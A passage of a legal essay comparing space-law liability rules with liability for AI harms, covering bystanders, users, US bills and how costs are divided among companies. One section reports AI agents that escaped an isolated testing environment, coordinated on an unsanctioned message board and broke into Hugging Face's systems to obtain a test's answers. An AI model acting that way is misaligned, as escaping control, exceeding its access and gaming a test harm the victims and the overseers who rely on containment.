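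Li regards the case as a success for the Convention. Canada did not have to prove fault, so the two sides could concentrate on the amount. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union may also have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute, and the reduction may reflect doubts about clean-up costs or simply a compromise between two figures. The settlement shows that a launching State paid a substantial sum without a finding of fault, but it is not authority for the view that clean-up costs count as damage or that strict liability binds States outside the treaty. The process was not especially quick either. More than three years passed between the crash and the protocol, even though nobody disputed whose satellite it was.

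There is better evidence on clean-up costs. The UN General Assembly's 1992 principles on nuclear power in space include properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up in compensation under the Convention. The principles are not binding, and they concern nuclear-powered objects, so the position is less certain for an ordinary satellite. Pedrazzi nevertheless considers them extremely important for interpreting the Convention.

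The United States also made a statement about strict liability in July 1979, when the space station Skylab was falling to Earth. NASA's general counsel said the country would pay anyone who could establish that Skylab had caused their damage. Schwartz and Berlin report that debris came down in Australia but nobody submitted a claim. This promise is clearer evidence than the Cosmos protocol of how a launching State understood its duty, because the Soviet Union accepted no duty in that protocol.

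### Why the two rules differ

The Convention gives no reasons for treating the ground and orbit differently. Li, drawing on a 1978 article by Herbert Reis, lists the need to prove fault as one of four main issues in negotiations that lasted almost a decade. Perry, citing the same article, writes that the negotiators were mostly worried about fragments of foreign spacecraft injuring people in their own territory. They paid much less attention to accidents in space, and recognised that States might later want a separate treaty on them. According to Li, the negotiators deliberately left fault undefined because collisions seemed unlikely and agreeing on a definition would have delayed the treaty.

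The negotiating history therefore explains the rule for the ground better than the rule for orbit. Later commentators supplied most of the arguments for treating the two differently, and some are stronger than others.

One argument for strict liability on the ground concerns who benefits from space activity. Li writes that launching States originally reaped all the rewards, so it was fair for them to bear all the harm. That is hard to maintain now that people everywhere use satellites for navigation and weather forecasts. Pedrazzi's argument, that the Convention fairly redistributes the cost of a dangerous activity that benefits humankind, holds up better. If a falling satellite destroys a farmer's barn, she has gained no more from satellites than her neighbours have, so there is no reason she should bear the loss for all of them.

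Strict liability also falls on the party that can do the most to prevent the harm. The launching State can influence the satellite's design, fuel and disposal, and strict liability gives it a reason to be careful about all three. People on the ground can do almost nothing to protect themselves except buy insurance, and they would then be paying for a risk that somebody else created. This difference in control is probably the strongest reason for Article II.

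The contrast between the ground and orbit is less sharp than it seems. Satellite operators can choose their orbits and sometimes steer out of the way, but many dangerous fragments are too small to track, and a satellite's owner can do little more to avoid those than a householder can.

The third consideration is evidence, because usually only the launching State knows what went wrong. Li quotes a source that calls proving that State's fault an "impossible burden" for bystanders. Fritz (2026), in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?*, similarly argues that people on the ground should not have to reconstruct events in a complex and often opaque environment. Canada, for example, waited a long time for basic facts about the Soviet reactor.

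But the difficulty of proving fault cannot explain the split by itself. Evidence is even harder to retrieve after an accident in orbit, as Perry notes, so that reason alone would make liability strict there too. A country with its own satellites may have engineers and tracking data that help it prove fault, but it still cannot see the other operator's records.

The case for fault liability in orbit depends more on operators there choosing to expose one another to the same kind of risk. Suppose a €10 million satellite and a €200 million satellite destroy each other in a collision. Under strict liability, the cheaper satellite's State would owe €200 million and receive €10 million, even if the other satellite's operator had ignored a warning and caused the crash. Under a fault rule, the outcome would depend on who behaved badly.

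Fritz argues, more practically, that high speeds, limited control and imperfect information would make strict liability in orbit hard to sustain. This is less convincing, because danger and unpredictability are normally reasons for strict liability.

The assumption of equal risk has also weakened. A company with thousands of satellites imposes far more risk on a country with one satellite than that country imposes on it, and the fault rule favours the company. A space tourist imposes no risk on anyone, yet Article III would make her government prove fault if another country's satellite hit her spacecraft.

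Some American law distinguishes people by role rather than location. According to Perry, courts may treat rocket launches as abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability on private operators, but only for harm outside the spacecraft. Florida and Virginia go further and protect operators from claims by participants who have been told of the risks. Location was a reasonable substitute for role when almost everyone in orbit was a trained astronaut on a government mission, but it will become a worse one if more people travel as passengers.

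### Whether autonomy weakens strict liability

Li argues that two of the reasons for Article II, control and evidence, are now much weaker. An AI system on board a satellite can make its own navigation or re-entry decisions, which the launching State may be unable to predict or direct. Information about space has also become easier to find. Websites track spacecraft, companies publish the results of their investigations, and the American regulator announces when it closes inquiries into accidents at firms such as SpaceX. Li adds that launches and re-entries have become safer.

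He would therefore change the rule for AI-controlled objects. The launching State would be strictly liable for damage on the ground only if the AI had not been properly certified for use in space. If it had been certified, the claimant would have to show that the system's operation fell below accepted standards of care. Li would keep the present rule until there are widely accepted standards for matters such as safety, reliability, transparency and human override.

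Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, think that shrinking human control challenges the space treaties but poses no particular difficulty for strict liability. A State must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, however autonomous the object is.

They have the stronger argument. Liability under Article II depends on whether the object caused the damage, not on who or what made the last decision. The Soviet Union had no control over Cosmos 954 as it fell, but that gave it no defence under the Convention. If a State had to be in control at the time, strict liability would not cover most dead satellites.

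Autonomy does not remove the State's reasons to be careful either. A launching State may not choose an AI system's final manoeuvre, but it can often decide whether to permit the system, how much testing to require and whether a human must be able to intervene. Strict liability gives it a reason to make those decisions well. Under Li's rule, a State could reduce its liability by handing control to a certified AI system. The exception could also become very large. In her introduction to Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, Bratu writes that human control is slowly decreasing and that some deep-space missions will be possible only without it.

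Li's point about evidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. A public notice that an investigation has closed does not give a foreign government the flight logs. When he discusses fault in orbit, Li says that AI decisions can be unpredictable and hard to decipher. If so, a victim on the ground needs strict liability more than before. Certification does not solve this problem, because the claimant might have to prove that the launching State's own approval process was inadequate. Li recognises this, which is why he wants agreed standards first.

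Suppose a certified AI system chooses a satellite's re-entry path, everyone involved has met every standard, and the satellite destroys a foreign village. Under Article II, the launching State owes full compensation. Under Li's rule, the villagers' government would probably recover nothing. A State that only lent its launch site may deserve reimbursement from the others involved, but that doesn't justify paying the villagers less.

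Greater safety is a better reason to reconsider Article II. Perry notes that American courts may stop treating rocket launches as abnormally dangerous once they become common. If re-entry became as safe and routine as ordinary flight, there might be an argument for relaxing the rule, but that argument would apply equally to satellites without AI.

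## Bystanders and participants in AI harm

The Liability Convention treats damage on the ground differently from damage in orbit. This mostly separates people who had no part in the activity from operators who chose to expose one another to risk. Location doesn't separate them when the harm comes from an AI system that runs a warehouse or answers email, so lawmakers who want the same split for AI need another way to tell these two kinds of victim apart.

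### Four possible lines

The closest equivalent for AI would require bystanders to show only that the system caused the damage, while participants would also have to prove fault. This protects people who had no chance to refuse the risk or ask for something in return. American law has a similar rule for dangerous activities such as blasting. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, denies strict liability to people who came close to the activity to get some benefit from it. A customer hurt by blasting while buying stone at a quarry would have to prove negligence, but the owner of a nearby house cracked by the same blast would not.

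People take part to different degrees, which makes it hard to separate participants from bystanders. A hospital patient whose scan goes through an AI system benefits from it but may never have heard of it. A warehouse worker has a contract with the company that uses the system but probably had no say in buying it. Treating both as participants would defeat the purpose of the rule, which makes sense only if a participant could have bargained or bought insurance beforehand.

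A second option is strict liability for physical harm and fault liability for economic harm. Physical damage reaches a limited number of people, but lost profits can spread much further, which is why courts in many countries restrict claims for purely economic loss. If an AI system brought down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops would lose sales, and some of their rivals would gain them. But AI agents do much of their work in accounts, files and messages. An agent that empties a pensioner's savings does more harm than a delivery robot that scratches a car, yet only the car's owner would benefit from strict liability.

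Lawmakers could also distinguish harm to the public from harm in a professional setting, since businesses can usually insure their property and negotiate with suppliers, and often have lawyers. This distinction works well for damage to a large company's inventory, but badly for people injured at work and for small shops that are no better able to protect themselves than a household.

The last way to draw the line is by the system rather than the victim, with strict liability for high-risk AI and fault liability for the rest. This would answer the objection that strict liability is absurd for a spelling checker. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for such a law. It would have made operators of AI systems on a high-risk list strictly liable for up to €2 million per incident for death and injury, and up to €1 million for property damage and some economic losses.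 The Commission never proposed it.

Any such list is hard to write for a technology with so many uses. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticise the draft AI Act for working backward from a vast range of harmful outputs to their causes. They would look instead at how often a system is deployed and whether the harm comes from inputs such as data and retraining. They were criticising the Act's safety duties, but a liability list would have the same problem. A chemical warehouse is plainly dangerous but not obviously a high-risk use under the Act. A general-purpose agent might sort invoices and adjust a factory's valves on the same day.

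### The warehouse's victims

In the warehouse case, the neighbours are bystanders, so they would recover their €6 million by showing that the system caused the damage. D, as a participant, would have to prove fault or rely on its storage contract with C.

That seems fair to D. Before moving its goods in, it could have asked how the system worked, negotiated over C's liability or insured the stock. Suppose the contract limits C's liability to €1 million and D pays a lower rent in return. D knew that any loss above that limit, here €3 million, would be at its own risk, and strict liability would give it protection it had chosen not to buy. D had no contract with A or B, so it could not bargain with them, but it could insure the stock without knowing who they were.

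The choice is harder if the accident also harms a company that runs a bakery on the same street and injures one of C's employees. The table compares three of the lines with the Product Liability Directive. It omits the high-risk line, which would treat all the victims alike.

| Victim and loss | Bystander line | Physical-harm line | Public or professional line | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
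| Neighbours' injuries and damaged homes | Strict | Strict | Strict | Yes, if the system was defective |
| Bakery's wrecked ovens | Strict | Strict | Fault | No |
| Bakery's lost sales while police close the street, with no damage to the bakery | Strict | Fault | Fault | No |
| Employee's injuries | Fault, on a simple reading | Strict | Fault | Yes, if the system was defective |
| D's €4 million of stock | Fault or contract | Strict | Fault or contract | No |

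The Directive does not distinguish bystanders from participants, but it limits who can claim and for what. Besides death and injury, it covers damage to an individual's property unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop that holds both work files and family photographs is covered. For data, it covers only destruction or corruption, and only if the data is not used for professional purposes. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no such threshold.

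The Directive also covers financial losses that result from covered damage, so an injured neighbour can claim lost wages. It gives no claim for pure economic loss, such as a week's pay that an unhurt neighbour loses because the street is closed. D is excluded both because it is a company and because its stock is professional property.

The employee does better under the Directive than under a simple bystander rule, which seems right. The bakery does worse, which is harder to defend because it had no more influence over the warehouse than the families next door. Damage to its ovens should be treated the same way as damage to their kitchens. Its lost sales are different, because strict liability to every business affected by a closed street could be enormous. The Convention also combines two tests, since even a victim on the ground must have suffered physical damage. A workable AI rule would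 probably do the same and impose strict liability for physical damage to anyone who had no real chance to bargain.

Even the neighbours would find it harder to claim under the Directive than under a rule copied from space law. They would have to show that the system was defective, and their claim would be against A and B, not C.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 does not fit any of these rules well. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about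 700 of them had carried out the attack.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

Hugging Face looks like a bystander. It works in the AI industry, but it took no part in OpenAI's test. Satellite operators expose one another to similar risks, but nothing Hugging Face did exposed OpenAI to a risk comparable to intrusion. This difference weakens the argument that anyone who connects a computer to the internet accepts the risk of intrusion, much as a satellite operator accepts the risk of collision.

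The harm also came before any deployment, with no fine-tuner or customer involved, so it is clear which company was responsible for the agents. Hugging Face still could not claim under the Directive, because it is a company. Its individual customers would have little chance of claiming either, because the agents apparently read datasets without destroying or corrupting them. In any case, the Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the EU market or put into service there, which excludes an experimental model in an American test.

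The Liability Convention covers harm from testing more naturally because it attaches liability to an activity, including failed launches. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities also applies even when no product is for sale, but it covers only physical harm. Hugging Face's losses were presumably the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and American courts rarely award damages for purely economic loss in negligence claims between strangers.

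The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also a poor fit. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove intentional unauthorised access, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks it could be argued that companies act knowingly once such incidents have happened several times. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but it expressly bars suits over negligent software design.

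### People v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

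Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, and it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It allegedly learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but, as Xinhua reports, publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

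Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether either law applies.

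Bonta is suing on behalf of the public, so even a complete victory would not pay for Hugging Face's losses. He is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher if it counted every customer reached by a misleading statement.

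Although public nuisance concerns harm to the community, Bonta's case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew and should have foreseen. A company that had taken every known precaution and had the same breakout would be much harder to sue for public nuisance. Under strict liability, Hugging Face's position would be the same whether or not the company had taken those precautions.

### The case for strict liability

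Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that negligence falls short because courts look for a particular precaution that the defendant should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer could therefore take every known precaution, still expose strangers to serious danger, and owe nothing if they are harmed. Courts are also unlikely to ask whether the company should have trained the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so it has to weigh that risk against its profits.

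Weil's second argument is that ordinary damages, even under strict liability, give developers too little reason to prevent harm so great that no one could pay for it. A company can lose no more than its assets and insurance, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts to hear a claim. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of failure.

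Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 10 chance of a €10 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that causes €1 trillion of losses beyond what the company could ever pay. The expected uncompensated loss is €1 trillion divided by 100,000, or €10 million. Because the smaller accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a court would have to add ten times the expected uncompensated loss, or €100 million, to the damages for that accident for the company to face the full expected cost. In general, the extra award is the probability of the catastrophe times its uncompensated cost, divided by the probability of the smaller accident.

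The formula depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which courts have no agreed way to estimate. If the true probability in the example were 1 in 10 million, the right award would be €1 million. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's argument for strict liability, the more practical part of his case, does not depend on this proposal.

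Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating the training or deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as Weil favours. Under the *Restatement*, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Much depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is now ordinary, but only a few companies train the most capable models. The physical risk is harder to establish. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents can escape a developer's control, but it caused no physical harm. Running a chemical warehouse with an autonomous system is a more promising candidate, though most of the danger comes from the chemicals.

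Strict liability would also discourage candour less than fault rules do. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that product cases depend on what a company knew and could foresee, so the developers that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. If a developer owed compensation regardless of what it knew, its lawyers would have less reason to discourage frank safety reports, although those reports could still affect punitive damages.

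### The case for negligence

Opponents of strict liability worry first about innovation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, several Republicans warned against falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On its own this is a weak objection, because a company whose products rarely hurt anyone would rarely have to pay.

The argument is stronger when the AI is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose human staff would cause three €10 million accidents in a warehouse over twenty years, one of them through carelessness, and an AI system would cause two. If the warehouse is liable for its staff only when they are at fault, but strictly liable for the AI, it would pay €10 million with human staff and €20 million with the AI, so the law would discourage the safer choice.

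The remedy is to attach strict liability to the danger, whether humans or AI are in charge. Germany's Environmental Liability Act, for example, makes operators of listed industrial installations strictly liable for the harm those installations cause to their surroundings. Under such a rule, the warehouse owner would pay €30 million with human staff and €20 million with AI, and so would have a reason to choose the AI.

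A small deployer, such as a five-person firm that uses an agent to manage its deliveries, cannot test the underlying model, and one serious accident could bankrupt it. Under negligence law, the firm would be liable only if it was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. That protects the firm, but it leaves the injured person with nothing if the firm was careful. Insurance is often the better solution. Germany makes the keepers of cars strictly liable and requires them to insure, and small firms there still run vans. Insurance would work less well for AI if insurers could not estimate the risk or refused to cover it.

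Negligence is a reasonable rule for the many ordinary cases where AI gives a poor answer, loses a file or delays an order. These losses are mostly economic and fall mostly on customers, and a contract or a negligence claim can deal with them. The case for stricter liability is strongest when a dangerous activity physically harms a stranger.

### Proposals in Congress

Most American proposals from autumn 2026 base liability on fault. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes only plans to introduce it.

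The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. The test for liability differs between operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

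This would fill much of the gap in the Hugging Face case, because it does not depend on physical harm or on proof that a human intended the attack. It would still require evidence of what the developer knew and which safeguards were reasonable. It would not help the warehouse's neighbours, because their case did not involve hacking.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further at the Senate hearing. LaCasse reports that he suggested strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also proposed letting consumers sue under the hacking statute when an AI agent carries out an attack. Under his proposal, strict liability would not cover Hugging Face's losses, but it would cover patients seriously injured or killed because an escaped agent disabled a hospital's equipment.

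Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Contract law protects third parties least, so the draft directly addresses the bystander problem.

Other senators have discussed a "duty of care". In the version that Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Because developers would owe this duty to a regulator, it may not give an injured person any claim. The same draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Victims could be worse off if that extended to state injury law and Congress put nothing in its place.

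The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave some victims without a remedy. Each of these bills, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse unless it passes by early January 2027.

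### Users

Users of AI systems are not bystanders, because they choose to use the product and benefit from it. But they are not participants in the way that D is, because they accept standard terms they cannot change and usually do not know how the system works.

Cases involving minors show most clearly why choosing to use a product should not count as accepting its risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide made claims about ChatGPT similar to those the mother made in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case. In its response that November, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to the boy's misuse of the product and cited terms barring under-18s from using it without a parent's consent. A court may reasonably ask whether a user ignored warnings. But a teenager's breach of terms he probably never read is a poor reason to deny his parents a claim,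 especially if the company could foresee that teenagers would use the product.

The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in April 2026, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to Senator Hawley's office. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves.

For adults, the more common harm is likely to be financial. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy 10 printer cartridges and it orders 1,000 at $30 each. American law allows software to make contracts for its user even if no human reviews them, so the seller may be able to demand the full $30,000. The customer could seek compensation from the agent's developer, but standard terms often limit it to a small amount. OpenAI's American consumer terms in 2025, for example, limited its liability to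 the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous year.

The Product Liability Directive treats users and bystanders alike, and a company cannot exclude or limit its liability to the victim by contract. This protects a user who suffers injury or recognised psychological harm. It does not help the buyer of the cartridges, whose loss is purely economic, although other European consumer law may invalidate unfair contract terms.

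American proposals address more of these issues. The AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the table of contents on Congress.wiki. According to a summary from his office (2026), Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require agents to act transparently in the user's best interest and set up a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) compares the duty to users to that of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put another person's interests first.

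A best-interest duty suits users well. It gives the user a claim if an agent spends $30,000 on an order that any sensible assistant would have questioned, without making the developer liable for every disappointing purchase. Strict liability that no contract can remove makes more sense when a defective system injures its user, because few users can judge that risk before they accept the terms.

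## Full payment to the victim, shares settled afterwards

Strict liability would spare the warehouse's neighbours from proving that anyone was careless, but it would not settle which of three companies has to pay, or what happens if one is bankrupt. The Liability Convention has separate rules on who pays for damage from joint launches, collisions and launches by international organisations, and AI accidents vary in similar ways.

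### Several States behind one launch

Under Article V of the United Nations convention, States that jointly launch a space object are each liable for all the damage it causes. A State that has paid may claim reimbursement from the other participants, and the participants may agree in advance how to divide the cost. Such an agreement does not limit the injured State, which can still demand the full sum from any or all of them.

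Suppose the satellite that Germany and France launched from Kazakhstan destroyed a €9 million factory in Poland, and the three launching States had agreed that Kazakhstan would bear none of the cost. Poland could still claim the full amount from Kazakhstan, whether or not it knew about the agreement. Kazakhstan would have to pay and then recover the money from Germany and France.

Article V does not fix the shares if the launching States made no agreement. It also sets no deadline or procedure for claims between them, and the Convention's one-year time limit and claims commission seem to be meant for the victim's claim. Recourse between launching States is untested, because the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 alone.

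Article V is the closest model for the warehouse, where several companies contributed to one system that caused one accident. The fit is imperfect because States that launch together have a common plan, whereas a developer may publish a model and never hear of the company that fine-tunes it. A common plan therefore cannot always justify making A answer for B's part. A better reason is that the harm cannot be divided, because nobody can tell how much of a neighbour's burns came from the base model.

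### Two objects that collide

Article IV applies when two States' space objects collide away from the Earth's surface and a third State suffers damage as a result. The two States are jointly and severally liable to the third, as joint launchers would be, but here the Convention also divides the cost between them according to how far each was at fault, or equally if nobody can establish that.

If an Indian and a Brazilian satellite collided and the wreckage did €9 million of damage in Kenya, Kenya could collect the full amount from either State without proving fault. India and Brazil would then argue about fault between themselves. If Brazil was two-thirds to blame, it would bear €6 million and India €3 million. If too much evidence had burned up to establish each State's share of the fault, each would bear €4.5 million.

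The AI equivalent is an accident between two separately built systems. Suppose a delivery company's AI agent sends the warehouse a wrong chemical label, and the warehouse system acts on it without checking. The neighbours could collect their €6 million from the companies behind either system. If the warehouse side was two-thirds at fault, it would bear €4 million and the delivery agent's side €2 million. The companies on each side would then divide their part, just as the launching States of each satellite would. On the warehouse side, with fault shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, A would bear €2.0 million, B €1.2 million and C €0.8 million.

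The same developer may be behind both systems. If A had also trained the delivery agent's model and owed half of that side's cost, it would pay another €1 million. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the making of cutting-edge models, so this could happen often. If one flaw in A's model caused errors in both systems, it would make more sense to treat the accident as a single failure with several contributors, as Article V does.

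### A first payer with others in reserve

An international organisation such as the European Space Agency can accept the Convention's duties as if it were a State. Article XXII(3) then makes the organisation and those of its members that have joined the Convention jointly and severally liable. But the victim must claim from the organisation first, and can pursue the members only if the organisation has not paid within six months.

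The six months begin only once the sum has been agreed or determined. A contested claim could take a year of negotiation, up to six months to appoint a commission, and a year for the commission to decide. The victim might then wait another six months for payment, about three years in all, before it could turn to the members. The commission's award is only a recommendation unless the parties have agreed to be bound, and it is unclear whether a recommended sum counts as "determined to be due".

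An AI version might make B pay first, because it sold the system, and make A and C liable only if B failed to pay. The neighbours would then have one company to deal with unless it defaulted. The rule would also discourage a large company from selling through a subsidiary with no money, if the parent were liable for whatever the subsidiary failed to pay.

A reserve payer needs some say over the amount, though, because a nearly bankrupt B has little reason to resist an inflated claim that others will end up paying. Members of an international organisation can influence how it negotiates, but A has no such influence over B. A six-month wait is also harder on a family with a damaged house than on a government, so an AI rule should probably use a shorter period, or require advance payments for urgent costs.

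### Dividing the neighbours' €6 million

Suppose the law makes A, B and C all liable, as Article V would, and a court divides the fault between them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. That assumes a court can decide what counts as fault when the system itself chose the harmful step. If all three companies are solvent, they bear €3.0 million, €1.8 million and €1.2 million. The neighbours could collect the whole sum from one company or a part from each without changing the final division.

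Now suppose B is bankrupt and can pay nothing. If each company owes only its own share, the neighbours receive €4.2 million and lose €1.8 million. Under joint and several liability they receive the full €6 million, and A and C have to absorb B's €1.8 million. If A and C split that amount in proportion to their own fault, A takes 50/70 and C takes 20/70, so A bears about €4.29 million in total and C about €1.71 million.

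The law needs an explicit rule for this last step. Without one, whichever company the neighbours collect from could be left with B's entire share. If they collected from C, it would pay €6 million, recover €3.0 million from A and bear the other €3.0 million, although it was the least to blame. If they collected from A, A would bear €4.8 million. Germany's Civil Code prevents this by making the remaining debtors share what a bankrupt one cannot pay.

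The table shows the alternatives, in millions of euros.

| Rule | A bears | B bears | C bears | Neighbours lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by fault, all solvent | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Equal shares, all solvent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Separate liability by fault, B bankrupt | 3.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Joint and several liability, shares by fault, B bankrupt | 4.29 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 |
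| Separate liability in equal shares, B bankrupt | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Joint and several liability, equal shares, B bankrupt | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| B pays first, A and C in reserve, shares by fault, B bankrupt | 4.29 | 0 | 1.71 | 0, after a six-month wait |

Under the six-month model, if B could still pay €1 million before it collapsed, A would bear about €3.57 million of the remaining €5 million and C about €1.43 million.

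An equal split is easy to apply because nobody has to investigate who did what, but it is crude. C pays two-thirds more than it would under a split by fault, while A pays €1 million less. If AI law copied Article IV's fallback, a company that expected a court to give it most of the blame would gain when nobody could establish fault, and so would have a reason to keep poor records. A better fallback would put the cost of missing evidence on the company that should have kept it.

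### The rules in the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive follows a similar pattern to Article V. Under Article 12, companies that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Article 14 lets a company that has paid pursue the others under national law. Article 15 prevents both contracts and national law from limiting the victim's claim, whereas the 1985 directive let Member States cap a producer's total liability for identical items with the same defect.

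In the warehouse case, A and B would each owe the neighbours the full €6 million if a defect in A's base model had made the system defective. If B were bankrupt, A would have to pay it all. C's mistakes in describing its stock would not reduce A's liability, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. A could try to recover C's share afterwards, but it would need a different legal basis under national law, because Article 14 covers only companies that are liable under the Directive, and C is not.

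If A's model was sound, A owes nothing. The neighbours could then collect only from the bankrupt B, and from C if ordinary national law made it liable. The Directive allows Member States to compensate victims in this position through special schemes but doesn't require them to. The Convention protects victims much better in such a case, because Kazakhstan would owe the full loss even if its launch site had worked perfectly.

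The Directive also lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, whereas the Convention allows this only for gross negligence or intent. A neighbour who stayed at an open window to film the gas cloud might lose part of the claim under the Directive but none of it under a rule copied from space law.

A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot recover compensation from that company if the manufacturer waived recourse by contract and the software company was a small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify. A company that has since outgrown the limits would keep the protection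 for its earlier software.

Despite the waiver, the victim can still collect everything from the small supplier. The rule helps a start-up whose model a car manufacturer has built into its vehicles, but it does little for B. In an AI supply chain, the small company is often the fine-tuner, which builds on a big developer's model and needs protection from that developer. The Directive leaves that relationship to contract and national law.

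### American limits on joint and several liability

Most American states have abolished or limited joint and several liability. Colorado has one of the stricter limits. Under Section 13-21-111.5 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a defendant in a case of death or injury to people or property generally pays no greater share of the damages than its percentage of the fault. Under that rule, the neighbours would lose the €1.8 million that B could not pay.

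Other states have compromised. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the whole loss only if it bears more than 50 per cent of the responsibility. At exactly 50 per cent, A would owe €3 million, but at 51 per cent it would owe all €6 million.

California generally keeps joint liability for financial losses such as medical bills and repairs, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the neighbours were owed €4 million for financial losses and €2 million for pain and suffering, B's bankruptcy would cost them B's 30 per cent share of the €2 million, or €600,000. California's courts do not apply this split to companies in the same defective product's chain of distribution, so A and B might each still be liable for the full €6 million.

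Colorado's legislature debated joint liability for AI in August 2025, when it met in special session to revise the state's 2024 AI law before the law took effect. The law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, proposed making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if an AI system violated the state's anti-discrimination or consumer protection law.

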